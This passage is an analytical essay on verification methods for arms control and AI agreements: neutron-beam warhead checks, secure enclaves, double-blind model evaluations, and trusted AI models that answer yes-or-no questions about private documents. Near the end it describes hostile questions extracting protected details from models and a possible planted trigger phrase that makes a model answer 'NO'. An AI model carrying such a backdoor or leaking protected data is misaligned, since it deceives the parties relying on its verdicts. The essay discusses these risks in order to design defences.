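*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that replaces the computer. It has about 500 simple parts, large enough to X-ray or take apart, and the raw signal reaches only 15 of them. The circuit counts the neutrons that pass through an object during two short time windows and discards everything else. The inspector compares the ratio of the two counts with the ratio for a trusted reference object. In a test at a US national laboratory, the circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium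 with a confidence of six standard deviations. But the test objects were simple plates, and the team hasn't yet tried to fool the circuit with an object of the wrong shape. No state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state.

Kowitt and colleagues also describe a way to build trust in the equipment. The inspecting side supplies *n* copies, the host takes all but two apart, and the inspection uses the remaining two interchangeably. They put the chance that a malicious substitution goes undetected at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. This is the chance that one particular pair escapes disassembly, so it applies to a fraud that needs both remaining devices to be rigged. But a host worried about leaks might think one rigged device is enough, and a single rigged device among ten would escape disassembly 20% of the time.

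A machine that reads documents can't be this simple. Modern processors have billions of transistors, far too small for anyone to check one by one. The alternative is a secure enclave, which encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't look inside. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each party checks this signature before sending anything, so it knows which program will handle the data.

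Google DeepMind and its partners have shown that organisations can test an AI model while keeping secrets from each other. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google couldn't see their test questions. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British AI safety institute had used only public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for both trials. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes posting signed results from such tests in a public registry, which would let other member states confirm a verdict.

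*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilot, describes a feature that comes close to a verified redaction. A party may black out part of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden part calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This assures the other side, without showing it the hidden code, that the code can't send data out.

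Their guarantees fail if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chip manufacturers. Outsiders also cannot inspect the lowest layers of the chips' software. Evaluators in Singapore could reasonably accept this for a set of test questions. China would have much more reason to worry about its best training method, because the American government could put pressure on an American chipmaker. Running each check on both an American and a Chinese chip would make a false verdict harder to arrange, since the two answers would have to match, but the secret could then leak from either chip.

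### An AI system as the reader

An enclave can count operations or run a test, but deciding whether a paragraph hides a breach requires understanding it. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving that job to an AI model. The model must be capable and trustworthy, it must keep no memory of what it reads, and fixed limits that everyone can verify must control its inputs and outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely. The two sides agree on a model and a question, the model reads the company's code, and it can output only "YES" or "NO". Inspectors could ask in the same way whether any restricted passage records a model leaving the project.

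Shumailov and colleagues concede that these guarantees rest on judgments about the model and its surroundings rather than on proofs, as in cryptography. In their early test, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right only 35% of the time when asked whether colourings of 1,000 random graphs obeyed a simple rule. That model is long out of date, and models' ability is no longer the main obstacle.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working version that uses three small open models to answer questions about private documents. Without special defences, hostile questions extracted the protected details from two of the models every time. Training the models to resist such questions and adding a second model to check each answer reduced leaks to between 0 and 5% in the document test, and the answers stayed almost as accurate.

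A rival government would keep asking questions, however. If each hostile question had an independent 1% chance of exposing something, 100 questions would have a 63% chance of exposing something at least once. Even yes-or-no answers add up, because 20 of them can identify one possibility among about a million. The parties would have to settle on a small number of questions in advance.

Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, and they leave aside attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Trust in the model is the harder problem. Both sides would need to inspect it, which in practice means using an open model. But a state with its own copy can rewrite its records until the model misses the breach. Whoever trained the model might also have taught it to answer "NO" whenever a certain phrase appears, much like a hidden switch in a warhead detector.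 Nobody can yet rule that out by examining the model's weights.

An AI reader shouldn't rule on disputed redactions, but it could help the panel decide which passages to open. Suppose it flags 80% of improper redactions and 5% of proper ones. If one redaction in 1,000 were improper, the panel would open about 50 flagged passages and have an 80% chance of finding it. Opening 100 passages at random would give a 10% chance. These rates are invented, and a state that had learned to fool the model would have more than a 20% chance of keeping an improper redaction from being flagged, so the panel should still open some passages at random. A wrong flag would mean only that someone already cleared to see the text read one passage unnecessarily.
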